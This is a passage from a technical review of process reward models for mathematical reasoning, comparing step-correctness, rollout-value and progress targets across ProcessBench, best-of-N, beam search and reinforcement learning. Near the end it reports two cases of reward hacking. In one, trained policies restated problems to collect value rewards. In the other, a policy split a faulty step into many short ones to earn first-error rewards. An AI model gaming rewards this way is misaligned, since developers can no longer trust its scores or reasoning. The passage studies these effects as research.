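| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 5.1 | 11.9 | 27.4 | 43.4 |

*Percentage of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step.*

In both checks, the share of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning rises steeply with difficulty. A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning on grade-school problems, but on Omni-MATH about half of the solutions with right answers are flawed. Zheng and colleagues found the same rise for every model that wrote solutions for ProcessBench, and no model was much worse than the others. The GSM8K figure of 3.5% comes from only 7 flawed solutions in 200, so it is compatible with the 5.1% in the other row.

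These errors vary in seriousness. The annotators' instructions covered wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. A solution can therefore count as flawed even if it correctly guesses a pattern from small cases or makes two mistakes that cancel out.

Stronger models still reach right answers through flawed reasoning, at least on questions chosen to elicit it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through flawed reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 right answers were flawed, compared with 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because of how the questions were chosen and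 because the models date from 2025, these are not general error rates for current models.

Sampling more solutions doesn't remove the problem either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy was higher when measured by an automatic answer check than by manual inspection of the solutions, and that the gap persisted as the number of samples grew. A best-of-N curve therefore overstates how often the selected solution is sound, meaning it has a right answer and no wrong steps.

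The rollout labels used to train many PRMs rely on the same answer check, so a completion that reaches the right answer by a flawed route counts as a success. Zheng and colleagues warn that this could invalidate many labels on difficult problems. Because the check is shared, a PRM trained on rollouts learns from the same kind of evidence that best-of-N uses to grade it, and both the labels and best-of-N wrongly treat some flawed solutions as good.

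### What perfect scorers would do

The two tests can give very different results. In an extreme hypothetical case, a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem. All eight contain a wrong step, but two still reach the right answer.

A perfect correctness scorer gives all eight solutions a score of 0, whether we take the product or the minimum of its step scores. Selection is then random, and it picks one of the two solutions with the right answer 25% of the time. A perfect value scorer, using the last step's score, gives those two solutions 1 and the others 0, so selection always succeeds. It also always succeeds with the sum of perfect progress scores.

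On error detection, the same eight solutions would give the opposite result. The correctness scorer locates the first error in all eight. The value scorer can miss the errors in the two solutions with right answers, because a completer that usually recovers from those mistakes keeps the value high. If it misses both, it locates at most six of the eight first errors, and fewer if the value drops at the wrong step in any of the other solutions.

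The correctness scorer fails at best-of-8 here only because no candidate is sound. If one of the six wrong solutions were sound instead, the correctness scorer would always pick it. The value scorer would also always pick a solution with a right answer, but it couldn't distinguish the sound solution from the two flawed ones that reach the right answer.

| Candidates | Perfect scorer | Picks a right answer | Picks a sound solution |
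|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right but flawed, 6 wrong | Correctness | 25% | 0% |
| 2 right but flawed, 6 wrong | Rollout value | 100% | 0% |
| 1 sound, 2 right but flawed, 5 wrong | Correctness | 100% | 100% |
| 1 sound, 2 right but flawed, 5 wrong | Rollout value | 100% | 33% |

*Two invented sets of eight candidates.*

How much accuracy a perfect correctness scorer loses therefore depends on how often a set contains right answers but no sound solution. Suppose each of $N$ independent solutions has a probability $p$ of reaching the right answer, and a fraction $f$ of right answers are flawed. Each solution is then sound with probability $s = p(1-f)$. A perfect value scorer picks a right answer with probability

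$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

and a perfect correctness scorer does so with probability

$$1-(1-s)^N + pf\,(1-s)^{N-1}.$$

The last term covers lucky random picks from sets with no sound solution. With $p = 0.3$, $N = 8$ and the Qwen model's Omni-MATH rate of $f = 0.434$, the value scorer reaches 94% and the correctness scorer 81%. With the GSM8K rate of 0.051, the gap shrinks to about one point. More samples also shrink it. At $N = 32$ the gap is about 0.2 points even with the Omni-MATH rate, because at least one of the 32 solutions is nearly always sound.

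Real problems vary more than this calculation allows for. On the 32 questions in the miracle-steps study, the baseline model produced no sound solution in 32 attempts, so even a perfect correctness scorer would have had only flawed solutions to choose from. Sampling more solutions may not help much on problems like these.

### How real PRMs treat flawed right answers

Real PRMs are far from perfect, and their mistakes may follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The results for the four sets of labels in the main comparison were as follows.

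| Training labels | Errors located in right-answer solutions | Best-of-8, product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 3.8 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's solutions | 22.2 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, Qwen's solutions | 26.2 | 65.3 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 38.2 | 64.9 |

*Both columns are mean percentages, over four ProcessBench subsets and over seven benchmarks respectively.*

The detection figures are unweighted averages over the subsets, which contain 7, 94, 161 and 259 of these cases. A single GSM8K solution can therefore move the average by 3.6 points, nearly the whole gap between the judge labels and Qwen's rollout labels. Skywork-PRM-7B averages 27.8% because it locates 4 of the 7 GSM8K errors, but it locates only 86 of the 521 errors overall, or 16.5%. The gap between human labels and the Math-Shepherd data remains when every case counts equally. The PRM trained on human labels then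 locates 33.4% of the errors, and the one trained on the Math-Shepherd data locates 3.6%.

These figures alone don't show that rollout labels make a PRM more likely to overlook errors when the final answer is right, since PRMs trained on them tend to miss errors in general. A better test is to compare how often each PRM finds the error in flawed solutions with right answers and in those with wrong answers. The published figures allow this because every ProcessBench solution with a wrong answer contains an error, so subtracting the right-answer cases from the total for flawed solutions gives the wrong-answer results. The MATH subset is the most useful here because it has a reasonable number of cases and the PRMs still find a fair share of the errors.

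| PRM | Training signal | Wrong answer (500 solutions) | Right answer (94 solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 19.0 | 12.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 23.2 | 13.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 22.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Humans | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge, where they agree | 68.0 | 68.1 |
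| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and judge, where they agree | 73.8 | 76.6 |

*Percentage of errors located on ProcessBench's MATH subset, by whether the final answer is right. Calculated from the results that Zhang and colleagues report.*

All four PRMs trained on plain rollout labels locate fewer errors when the final answer is right than when it is wrong, while the three whose training involved correctness labels don't. We would expect this if training on rollout labels makes a PRM accept mistakes that don't prevent a right answer. If the errors in right-answer solutions were just subtler, the PRM trained on human labels should also find fewer of them, and it doesn't.

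This evidence is limited because only the first PRM in the table shows a difference well beyond chance, at about three standard errors. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the same PRM again locates a much smaller share of the errors when the answer is right, but the other three rollout-trained PRMs show almost no difference. Those three locate few errors of any kind on these problems, so any difference would have to be small.

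### Whether best-of-N scores are inflated

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N overstates how well PRMs perform. They argue that when a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, a PRM that detects the flaw may score the solution low and do worse on best-of-N, while a PRM that misses the flaw scores it high and does better.

The argument holds as a warning about what best-of-N measures. If 60% of the selected solutions have the right answer, but 40% of those reach it through flawed reasoning, only 36% of the selected solutions have both a right answer and sound reasoning. The 60% is the right figure for someone who only needs final answers, but it overstates how well the PRM checks reasoning.

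It is less clear that this tolerance explains the ranking in Qwen's experiment. The detection and best-of-8 results show opposite trends for only three of the four PRMs, although Zhang and colleagues describe the trends as completely opposite. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data tolerates right answers with flawed reasoning far more than the others do, so its best-of-8 score should be inflated the most, but that score is the lowest.

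The results by benchmark don't fit well either. Since flawed right answers are much more common on hard problems, rollout labels should have their largest advantage there. Yet on OlympiadBench, the hardest of the benchmarks with a known rate of flawed right answers, human labels do very slightly better than Qwen's rollout labels. The rollout labels' overall lead comes mostly from Minerva Math and reverses under the minimum rule. Tolerating flawed right answers can produce a reversal between the two tests, and probably contributes to this one, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the one-point gap.

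In practice, a PRM can detect errors better without losing accuracy in best-of-8. The two Qwen PRMs trained on consensus-filtered labels locate an average of 53.9% and 58.1% of the errors in solutions that reach the right answer, more than any other PRM that Zhang and colleagues tested on these cases. They also have the highest best-of-8 scores among those PRMs. Current PRMs make so many other mistakes that a better one can improve on both tests at once. The conflict between the two tests should matter more as PRMs approach the best performance their targets allow.

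A direct test would have people check the solutions each PRM selects, then report how often the answer is right and how often the solution is sound. If PRMs trained on rollout labels had more right answers but not more sound solutions, that would be strong evidence of inflation. The test would need only one annotated solution per problem for each PRM, and fewer when PRMs select the same solution.

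### Where the lowest score falls

Zhang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that researchers' focus on best-of-N has made PRMs more like ORMs. Under the product or minimum rule, the lowest step score largely determines a solution's total, so they counted how often that score falls on the final step, which usually states the answer, in the best-of-8 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

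| PRM | Training signal | Lowest score on the final step |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 9.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge, where they agree | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and judge, where they agree | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Humans | 26.8% |
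| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 44.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole-solution labels | 52.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Whole-solution labels | 54.6% |

*The two Skywork PRMs, at 30.9% and 42.2%, also fall within this range.*

Correct solutions in ProcessBench average 5 to 9 steps, depending on the subset. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, it would fall on the last one roughly 11% to 20% of the time. The first five PRMs in the table are in or near that range. For the PRMs above 40%, the final step clearly has an outsized influence, so their best-of-8 results are weak evidence of how well they score the earlier steps.

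But the figures don't group the PRMs by training target. PRMs trained on rollouts appear near both ends of the range, and the one trained on human labels falls between them. Two PRMs trained on labels made by the same Math-Shepherd method have shares of 9.8% and 44.5%. That difference must come from something other than the training target, such as the base model or the details of training.

A large share isn't necessarily a fault either. A perfect value scorer would give the final step 0, the lowest possible score, when the answer is wrong and 1, the highest, when it is right. If a third of the solutions were wrong, the lowest score would fall on the final step about a third of the time, allowing for ties. A correctness scorer that treats a prefix as wrong once it contains an error would give its lowest score to every step from the first error onward, including the final one. Telling useful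 judgement from a bias towards the end would require splitting the figures by whether the answer is right.

The figures also do not show that optimising for best-of-N caused the shift. They come from finished models, and the EurusPRM models, which have the largest shares, were trained on whole-solution labels from the start. Testing the causal claim would require checking whether a single PRM's share rose as its developers tuned it for best-of-N.

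### What a step reward should measure

Researchers disagree over the tests because they disagree over what a step score is for. Zhang and colleagues hold that correctness is a fact about the step, so a step's label shouldn't depend on what happens later. They argue that labeling correct steps below 1 makes it harder for a PRM to tell good steps from bad. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* adds that correctness shouldn't depend on which policy finishes the solution either. In its experiment, agreement between hard rollout labels and human labels on PRM800K's test steps ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, depending on which of seven completers was used.

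Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, want a policy that reaches the right final answer as reliably and efficiently as possible, and they judge success by matching the final answer against the known one. They see step rewards as a means to that goal. They suggest that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer, and that rewarding only correct and relevant steps could discourage such steps.

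Suppose a policy working on the counting problem guesses that the answer is 500, tries the same method on the numbers from 1 to 10, sees that it gives the wrong count and starts again. A correctness label penalizes the guess because it is wrong, and under the first-error convention no later step can make up for it. But the guess may have led the policy to the test that exposed the problem. Rollout value and progress can credit the guess for this, but only if the completer also benefits from it.

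Neither side's premise establishes which target is best. Correctness may well be a fact about the step, but that doesn't make it the most useful thing to reward. Dependence on the completer is noise only if the label is meant to measure correctness, whereas a rollout value depends on the completer by definition. On the other side, aiming to raise final-answer accuracy assumes that a right answer is all anyone wants from the solution, so Setlur and colleagues' measure gives full credit to the solution in which two slips cancel.

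The two views are compatible because they concern different uses. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concluded from its ProcessBench results that labels for individual steps remain particularly important for locating errors.

The correctness view fits uses where people will read or rely on the reasoning itself, such as marking a student's work, checking a proof, or pointing a reviewer to the step that needs attention. It also fits ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built to help supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check. A supervisor who doesn't know the final answer needs more help than one who does, and can't use a right answer as a substitute for sound steps.

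Setlur and colleagues' view fits uses where the goal is a final answer that someone can check, such as choosing among sampled answers or searching for a solution to a problem with a single numerical answer. Zhang and colleagues partly agree. They note that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, say that value models are particularly well suited to search, and suggest combining the two kinds of score.

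The better target for reinforcement learning is less clear. If the only aim is a higher score on a benchmark that checks final answers, a reward for progress or value matches that aim. But it can reinforce flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, and Zheng and colleagues interpret the error rates they report as a sign that training on final answers alone has the same weakness. A developer who wants both right answers and reasoning that people can trust needs a correctness signal, either in the reward or in a separate check on the trained policy.

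## Measuring whether step scores guide search and training

In best-of-N, a PRM ranks solutions that the policy has already finished. In search, its scores determine which solutions the policy finishes, and in reinforcement learning they change the policy. Researchers judge nearly all experiments on these uses by final answers, so rollout value and progress should have an advantage over correctness. The published results support this less clearly than one might expect, mainly because few experiments compare the targets directly.

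### A bad step from a good position

Setlur and colleagues use a beam search that holds up to B partial solutions. The policy samples C possible next steps for each, and the B extended solutions with the highest scores go into the next round. With B = 16 and C = 3, each round produces 48 candidates and discards 32.

Setlur and colleagues object that rollout value, though it tracks the chance of reaching a right answer, mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position before it. In their example, the beam holds two partial solutions and the policy proposes three next steps for each. One step from the first solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and one from the second raises it by 0.20. The first solution started from a much better position, so its value is still higher after the bad step. With room for only two candidates, a beam ranked by value keeps the harmful step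 and drops the second solution entirely.

The starting values in this table are invented, but the changes match the example:

| Candidate step | Value before | Value after | Progress | Progress of a best-of-4 prover | Value + 0.5 × prover's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the stronger position | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.015 | 0.542 |
| From the weaker position | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.178 | 0.589 |

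*Ranking by value favours the first step, and the combined score in the last column favours the second.*

Ranking by value may not be a mistake here. If the policy finished each solution once and the values were exact, the first would succeed 55% of the time and the second 50%, whatever their earlier values were. The case for progress therefore needs a different justification, and Setlur and colleagues offer exploration. A beam that ranks by value can fill up with continuations of one promising start, and if that start turns out badly, they all fail. Keeping a solution that has just improved gives the search a second approach to fall back on. Progress could also help because a PRM's values are only estimates, and the change from the previous estimate may contain information that the latest one lacks.

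### Combining value and progress

Setlur and colleagues rank steps by $Q+\alpha A$, which adds the prover's progress, weighted by $\alpha$, to the policy's value. In reinforcement learning, adding progress under the policy itself would only rescale the update, because a standard update already compares each step with the policy's average from the same point. A prover that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds doesn't help either, because its chance of success hardly changes from one step to the next.

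For search, they chose the weight that worked best in beam search on held-out MATH problems, which was 0.5 for the two smaller policies and 0.2 for the largest. The weight can change how steps rank. In the table above, a weight of 0.2 would give the first step 0.547 and the second 0.536, the same order as value alone.

The main search experiments use a best-of-4 prover, which succeeds if any of four attempts is right. On hard problems, this widens the gap between steps. If one step leaves the policy with a 5% chance of success and another with 10%, the best-of-4 prover's chances are about 18.5% and 34.4%, so the gap grows from 5 points to about 16. On easier problems the gap shrinks, as it did in the counting problem.

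The results from Setlur and colleagues fit the view that a prover can be weaker than the policy as long as it distinguishes the policy's good steps from its bad ones. With the smallest policy, they tried provers from best-of-2 to best-of-32, and best-of-4 worked best for every beam size. They also used models of different sizes as provers for one another. The 9-billion-parameter model was the best prover for the 2-billion-parameter policy, and the 27-billion-parameter model was the best for the 9-billion-parameter policy. But the largest policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

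### Progress compared with outcome rewards

The best-known results in *Rewarding Progress* compare beam search using the combined score with best-of-N using an ORM. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and used each as a policy. They used the value model to select the final solution from the beam. Beam search was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N for the same amount of compute.

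They also report that it was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. This is how much less computation beam search needs to match the ORM's accuracy with 128 complete solutions, counting the candidate steps it discards. Their detailed discussion gives higher figures for the same measure, 10 times for the two smaller policies and 5 times for the largest, so the lower range is safer to quote.

Neither figure isolates the training target, because the comparison changes both the score and the search method. An ORM that ranks finished solutions can't stop the policy from continuing one that will fail. Part of the gain may come from the score itself, since reranking 128 complete solutions per problem from the 9-billion-parameter policy was about 4% more accurate with the combined score than with the ORM. The rest must come from applying the score during the search, and a good value score might also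 provide much of that gain.

### Progress compared with rollout value

The direct comparison with value-based PRMs is narrower. With the 9-billion-parameter policy, beam search was eight times as compute-efficient with the combined score as with rollout value alone. A beam ranked by the combined score was also more likely to contain at least one correct answer than a beam ranked by value or the same number of independently sampled solutions. This supports the exploration argument because it measures what the search found before a final solution is chosen.

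Both searches can use the same trained value model because the best-of-4 prover's values can be calculated from the policy's own, so the comparison is fairly clean. The combined score mainly adds the model's estimate for the previous prefix, which an ordinary value-based search discards.

A different prover may not be necessary for search. When Setlur and colleagues tuned the weight, they used each policy as its own prover, and weights from 0.2 to 0.6 all beat value alone for all three policies. This supports including progress in some form, separate from their argument about which prover to use.

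In another test, they predicted whether a solution would succeed by applying a cutoff to the score after each step. Predictions from the combined score had fewer errors than those from value alone at every step, most clearly near the start. This couldn't happen with exact values, because the exact chance of success from a prefix already reflects all the information the prefix contains about the outcome. The learned values must therefore contain errors that the progress term partly corrects. For instance, if the model overrates an entire line of reasoning, subtracting its previous estimate removes some of the shared error. If this explanation is right, the progress term would improve predictions less when the value model is more accurate.

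They also compared the two rewards in a toy problem where they could calculate the values almost exactly. A small network had to learn to write sequences of ten symbols containing a hidden run of five, and it earned a reward only if the whole run appeared. In this setting, rewarding steps by the network's own value is equivalent to rewarding the outcome, and it was ineffective. When they added progress measured under a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 training rounds. Provers that were much weaker or much stronger gave almost no benefit. Estimation errors can't explain this gain, so progress under a different policy can help training even when the values are accurate. It is less clear how much of the effect carries over to language models.

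For language models, Setlur and colleagues describe what went wrong when they used value in reinforcement learning, but they don't report accuracies for the comparison. When they replaced the prover's progress with the prover's value, the policy learned to begin every answer by restating the problem, and several training runs ended this way. In one example, the policy restates a question about choosing 4 committee members from 25 and writes down the right formula, but gives 104,005 as the answer instead of 12,650.

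A capable prover succeeds just as often after a restatement as before it, so the restatement has a high value but zero progress. Setlur and colleagues point out that the two rewards are equivalent in an idealised update. Progress subtracts the value before the step, which is the same for every step the policy could take next, so the subtraction doesn't change which step is best. Real training samples only a few steps at a time, and the subtraction then removes much of the noise. The collapse is therefore a practical reason to use progress, and a different training method might avoid it while still using value.

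Setlur and colleagues' experiments compare progress only with rollout value and outcome rewards, so they don't test a PRM trained on correctness labels. The paper does cite three earlier studies in which PRMs that predict step correctness added little to outcome rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Correctness scores in search

Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *FROM STATIC TO DYNAMIC*, ran beam search with PRMs trained on both human labels and rollout labels. The paper is mainly about making rollout labels with less compute. Its method starts with 6 rollouts per prefix and adds more, up to 32, where the estimate is uncertain, so prefixes with values near 0.5 get about 20 rollouts and those near 0 or 1 get about 7. They trained a PRM on the resulting soft labels and compared it with several public PRMs, using four policies and a beam size of five.

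| PRM | Labels | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek | Rollouts | 15.2 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 25.7 | 18.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | Rollouts | 21.6 | 25.6 | 18.7 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Humans | 21.3 | 26.8 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 23.8 |
| Ma and colleagues' PRM | Rollouts, adaptive | 24.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.2 | 26.5 |

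*Beam search accuracy, averaged over AIME, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last column is the mean over the four policies.*

The PRM trained on human labels scores between the rollout-trained PRMs. It scores about the same as the Math-Shepherd PRM, although its base model is stronger at mathematics. Its base model and the new PRM's both come from the Qwen2.5-Math family, but the new PRM scores 2.7 points higher on average.

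Overlap between the training and test problems could also explain that lead. Ma and colleagues report generating their training data from problems in MATH500 and GSM8K, and MATH500 is one of the four tests. They score rollouts against the known answers, so the PRM could have learned which answers to these problems are right. Its average lead over the human-label PRM is 4.2 points on MATH500 and 2.2 points on the other three benchmarks. The 2.2-point lead is the fairer estimate of the target's effect, but it also reflects differences in the training solutions.

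Guided beam search improved surprisingly little on picking the best of only four complete solutions. With the human-label PRM, the mean rose from 23.7% to 23.8%. It rose by 0.4 points with the Math-Shepherd PRM and by 0.7 with the new PRM. The three PRMs rank in the same order under both methods, so these results reflect differences between the PRMs more than any special demands of search.

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team got a similar result with greedy search, the simplest kind of guided search. The policy samples several next steps, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring one. With their 72-billion-parameter PRM, greedy search reached 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for best-of-8 with an ORM. This PRM is among the best at finding errors, but that isn't enough for greedy search, because a valid step can still fail to lead to a solution and the search can't return to a step it has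 discarded.

### Rollout value and progress as training rewards

*MATH-SHEPHERD* reported an early success for step rewards in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a model in small updates towards higher reward. In one version, an ORM rewarded the whole solution at the end, while in the other, a PRM trained on hard rollout labels gave a reward after each step. They also tried fine-tuning the policy on its own correct solutions.

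| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with an ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with a PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

*Accuracy with one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token.*

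The PRM beats the ORM in all four columns, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, so the step rewards seem to help. But rewarding the outcome with the ORM alone provides nearly two thirds of the total gain in each case. The experiment doesn't include a PRM trained on step correctness, and its outcome reward is a trained model's prediction. Since the training problems have known answers, checking the final answers against them would have been a tougher baseline.

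Setlur and colleagues report larger gains from the combined score. They ran reinforcement learning only on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma policies, not on the largest. Policies trained with the combined score were over 6% more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone, and they needed only a fifth to a sixth as many training examples to reach the same accuracy. As in search, a strong prover was unnecessary. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though both overtook it early in training.

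The policies trained this way also found a wider range of solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller policy was over 7 percentage points more likely to solve a problem at least once than the one trained on outcomes alone. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the original model, which suggests it had narrowed to a few approaches. With only an outcome reward, a failed solution lowers the probability of all its steps, including the good ones. A progress reward can still favour a step that helped, so the policy keeps trying it.

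These are the strongest published gains for progress as a reward, but they come from two models of one family on one dataset. The best weights were 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger, far higher than in search. Most weights from 0.5 to 6 did better than outcome rewards, though by different amounts, so the result doesn't depend on one particular weight.

Ma and colleagues provide a rare comparison of rollout value and correctness as rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with PPO four times, using a different PRM each time. On MATH500, the policy reached 61.6% with their own PRM, 53.4% with the one trained on human labels and 55.6% with Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which used consensus filtering. On GSM8K, the same three policies scored 83.5%, 82.2% and 80.0%, respectively.

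These results are too weak a basis for preferring value to correctness. Rollout labels appear to do much better, and Qwen's PRM appears to have little advantage despite being so good at finding errors, but Ma and colleagues also took their training problems from MATH500 and GSM8K. Only the third test, a Hungarian mathematics exam, avoids this overlap. There the policy scored 53.1% with their PRM, 46.9% with Qwen's and 43.8% with the one trained on human labels. These percentages are consistent with an exam of 32 questions, which would make the leads two and three questions. Ma and colleagues also don't report the policy's accuracy before PPO, so it's unclear whether any of the four rewards improved it.

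### Rewarding everything before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses correctness scores only to decide which part of a wrong solution to blame, not as the reward itself. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method. In GRPO, the policy generates a group of solutions to each problem, and an answer check scores each one 1 or 0. Training then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO gives every part of a solution the same credit or blame.

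This penalizes many good steps. Liu and colleagues found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions from training had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, these correct openings made up 34% of the solution. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This suggests that the openings were useful, but each got another 32 attempts, or up to 1,024 per problem, so some successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

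Their method, verifiable prefix policy optimisation, gives a right solution the full reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first error earn a smaller reward of 0.5, and everything from the error onwards earns 0. The method then subtracts the group's average reward, counting each wrong solution in proportion to how much of it earned the 0.5. Suppose the policy writes four solutions, and the first 40% of each wrong one is correct:

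| Group of four | Reward | Right solution | Wrong solution, before the error | Wrong solution, from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right | Answer check only | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One right | First-error reward | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| None right | Answer check only | – | 0 | 0 |
| None right | First-error reward | – | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Three right | Answer check only | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
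| Three right | First-error reward | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.80 |

*Credit for each part of an invented group of solutions. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the table leaves out.*

When no solution is right, the answer check gives the policy nothing to learn from, but the first-error reward still favours correct openings. When most solutions are right, the correct opening of a wrong solution gets negative credit because the average reward is high. Liu and colleagues found that raising these negative values to zero worked better for a model that was already instruction-tuned.

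They also prove that this advantage can be very large in a simplified problem. If a solution needs $H$ correct choices in a row and few paths succeed, the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes grows roughly as $2^H/H$. With the first-error reward, it grows roughly in proportion to $H$, because the policy can learn one choice at a time. The gains in practice are much smaller.

Liu and colleagues used Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM to find the first error, with a cutoff of 0.8 chosen on ProcessBench. They compared the method with plain GRPO and two other ways of using step-level information. One adds the PRM's average step score to the answer check. The other gives a wrong solution a higher reward if a larger share of its steps comes before the first error, but spreads that reward over the whole solution.

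| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| Answer check only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Answer check plus average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Answer check plus share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| First-error reward | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

*Mean accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem.*

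The first-error reward beats the answer check by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while adding the average step score makes the policy 1.4 to 3.1 points worse. So how a training method uses step scores can matter as much as what the scores estimate. If an experiment uses raw correctness scores in the reward and finds no benefit, that is poor evidence against correctness as a target.

The gains are modest and uneven. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the average improvement comes from one contest, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. Without it, the lead over training on the answer check alone is about half a point. The results are more encouraging with many attempts, where the same model solves 59.9% of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at least once in 128 tries, compared with 53.3% with the answer check alone. Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern with progress rewards,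 and for a similar reason, since both rewards protect good steps in failed solutions.

The policy also learned to exploit the first version of the reward. The method identifies steps by labels such as "Step 1", which the policy writes. The policy could split a long, faulty step into many short ones, so that more of its text came before the first error and earned reward. The number of steps per solution rose sharply. Liu and colleagues stopped most of this by withholding the reward from the last part of each correct opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement, and accuracy also improved. Even perfectly accurate PRM scores would not close this loophole, because the policy controls where steps begin and end.

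The main experiments use only this PRM. Repeating them with a PRM trained on plain rollout labels, and everything else unchanged, would show whether better error detection leads to better training. The method also uses the PRM only when the final answer is wrong, so flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, for example because two errors cancel out, still earns the full reward for every step.

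## Turning rollout values into correctness labels

The PRM that Liu and colleagues used to find first errors was trained partly on rollouts, yet its scores resemble correctness labels much more than chances of success. The Qwen team, which developed it, started with rollout labels because they require only a completer and an answer key, then discarded those that looked unreliable. Others have since tried different ways to get correctness labels from rollouts, some without a judge model.

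### How many successes a correct step needs

A developer who runs 8 rollouts per step can label a step correct if at least one rollout succeeds, or require more successes. Zhang and colleagues tried every possible threshold on 3 million training samples.

| Successes needed among 8 rollouts | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 65.5 |
| 2 | 40.2 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 64.8 |
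| 5 | 36.6 | 64.9 |
| 6 | 35.6 | 64.5 |
| 7 | 33.6 | 64.6 |
| 8 | 29.5 | 64.4 |

*Results of PRMs trained on hard labels with different thresholds.*

A higher threshold mislabels fewer wrong steps as correct but more correct steps as wrong. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of 8 rollouts succeeds 57% of the time, but at least two succeed only 19% of the time. If the completer succeeds 90% of the time after a correct step, all 8 rollouts succeed only 43% of the time, so a rule that requires all 8 marks that step as wrong more often than not. If it succeeds half the time, all 8 succeed only once in 256 attempts.

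Each of these mistakes affects more than one label, because Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first negative label. If the completer solves a problem half the time, the strictest rule nearly always cuts a solution to its first step and labels that step wrong. The PRM is then trained on many sound first steps labelled as errors and few later steps.

The threshold also changes what the PRM's score means. With a threshold of one success, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a rollout value of about 0.083. If all 8 rollouts must succeed, it corresponds to

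$$Q^8 = 0.5,\quad\text{so}\quad Q\approx 0.917,$$

and a cutoff of 0.5 flags any step from which the completer fails more than about one time in twelve. A different cutoff could undo some of this, but it couldn't restore the deleted steps.

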